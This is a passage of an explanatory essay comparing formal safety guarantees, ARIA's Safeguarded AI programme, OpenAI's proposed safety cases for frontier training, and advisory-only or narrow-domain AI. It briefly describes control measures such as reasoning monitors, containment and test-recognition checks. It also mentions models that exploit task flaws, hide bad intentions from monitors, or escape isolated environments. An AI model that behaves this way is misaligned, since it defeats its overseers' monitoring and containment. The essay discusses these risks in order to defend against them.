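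An imperfect world model also limits how much assurance a proof can give. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that could cause one. The upper bound on the overall chance of a disaster is then about 1%, and a stronger proof from the same model would not lower it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainties the model's builders can estimate, but less well for things they have never thought of.

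They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI only has to predict the effects that matter to its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover every way it could cause harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

Their best answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes those assumptions explicit so others can challenge them. This is a strong reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that a proof for a general-purpose agent is feasible.

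The disagreement is much smaller for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with products such as computers that provably reject anyone without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A critic could welcome both and still doubt that the method will ever work for an agent that can do almost any office job.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

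The British government's research agency, ARIA, is funding the largest test of these ideas among the efforts described here. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Nora Ammann has replaced its first director, David Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser.

ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before anyone used them. ARIA has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to open-source tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. It also cancelled a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or plans physical processes. Existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, will run to completion.

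Cybersecurity is now ARIA's first priority. Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can often state exactly what a program should do. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software held up when security experts attacked a helicopter that used it. Proving that software is correct becomes much harder as programs grow, and Ammann hopes that AI will do most of the extra work.

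The programme's possible applications still include grid balancing, dispatch and planning new lines, but Ammann does not report a completed grid controller. She warns in her plan that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable".

She proposes certificates instead. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles. If each step halves a grid's deviation x from its normal state, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, and the grid returns to normal. For complicated systems, a neural network can learn a suitable function, and a smaller trusted program checks that it falls everywhere in the safe region. The check depends on the equations for the grid, so it cannot detect a relay missing from them.

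The change of plan is only weak evidence against guaranteed safe AI. ARIA attributes it mainly to AI's unexpectedly fast progress, and Ammann also thinks that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither cites a failed proof. But fewer projects will now test the method on physical infrastructure, where the critics' doubts about world models are harder to answer than in software.

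### Safety cases for training AI

The main attraction of safety cases for advanced AI is their flexibility. They can combine proofs with tests, monitoring and expert judgement, so a company can write one before anyone has a complete world model. Researchers are still debating what a safety case for AI should contain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of safety cases. In one existing template, a model is judged safe because it cannot carry out harmful cyber attacks, an argument that fails once a new version can carry them out.

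In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each increase in a model's abilities can bring unexpected behaviour.

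The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed safeguards in alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and would block a model from proceeding if it recognised tests too often. They would have strong models attack the isolated training environments to find weaknesses. A live monitor could pause a run automatically, and records that nobody can alter would help investigators afterwards.

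The automated graders that score a model during training would not see the model's written reasoning. If they did, the model might learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them, and the monitor that reads the reasoning would miss them.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. It also concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access.

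OpenAI relies on defence in depth, which works well only if the layers don't share a cause of failure. A capable model that hid its intentions and found a hole in its isolated environment could defeat both monitoring and containment. Testing the defences against attacks by today's strongest models is useful, but it is like building a dike to withstand the highest flood on record. The next model may be better at escaping, and nobody knows how large a safety margin would be needed to contain it.

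thezvi thinks that OpenAI's plan would be a great improvement if the company carried it out fully, but is not sure it would be enough. One weakness is that the company largely judges its own evidence. Internal advisers may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is a regulator with the power to stop a training run.

### Keeping AI to advice or a narrow domain

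Restricting what an AI may do avoids much of the difficulty, because it leaves less to predict or prove. A controller that may only adjust one pump between two fixed, safe speeds cannot flood a city in an unforeseen way. A robotaxi company can keep its cars out of storms. An AI that only advises leaves the final decision with a person, who may know something missing from the AI's data.

Advice can also carry a partial guarantee. Ammann describes "certified decision-support", in which a planning tool makes recommendations that people can check against a formal model. An operator would see that a plan passes the N-1 check before approving it, and could concentrate on whether the model fits the day's conditions.

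Human approval is impractical for some useful applications because the decisions are too fast or too numerous. The Iberian cascade, for example, left no time for anyone to read a recommendation and act on it. People may also approve advice without examining it. Suppose an AI makes 500 recommendations a day, of which five are dangerous. An operator who catches 80% of the dangerous ones lets one through each day. If good results make the operator less careful and the catch rate falls to 20%, four get through.

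A narrow domain works only if the system can leave it safely when conditions change, which can happen without warning. The controller or its backup therefore still has to handle the first minutes outside the domain, however strictly the company defines that domain.

### Where the positions really part

For a single pump or battery, supporters of all these approaches could agree on a limited domain, a verified controller and a simple fallback. They disagree mainly about general-purpose agents that nobody can yet model well. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would require a quantitative guarantee before allowing the most dangerous uses. Supporters of safety cases would accept a mixture of weaker evidence if independent reviewers found it convincing. Those who favour restriction would not give the agent control. Critics of formal proof could support either safety cases or restriction.

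The critics should reconsider if an AI system with a formal guarantee ran part of a real grid through several severe events, and outside engineers searched hard for omissions in its world model and found none that mattered. Supporters should become less confident if researchers keep producing proofs for software but not for physical systems. A failure caused by something the world model left out would be especially informative, because it would show whether the system's builders had understood their own uncertainty.

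Safety cases would be easier to judge if companies stated in advance how often they expected serious incidents and then published how often they occurred. Confidence in the reviews should fall if several cases pass review and the systems then fail in ways the cases called very unlikely, and rise if reviewers reject weak cases and companies stop work as a result. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is modest evidence that a company will act on bad test results, but outsiders did not force the decision.

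The case for limiting AI to giving advice depends on how well people catch its mistakes under pressure. Grid operators could test this by running the same simulated cold spell with two teams, one that must approve every action and one that supervises an automatic system. Some of the AI's recommendations would be dangerous, and communications would fail partway through. Requiring human approval would be a poor safeguard if the first team approved most of the dangerous recommendations or acted too late to prevent a collapse, but operators would have good reason to keep the requirement if the team caught those recommendations in time.
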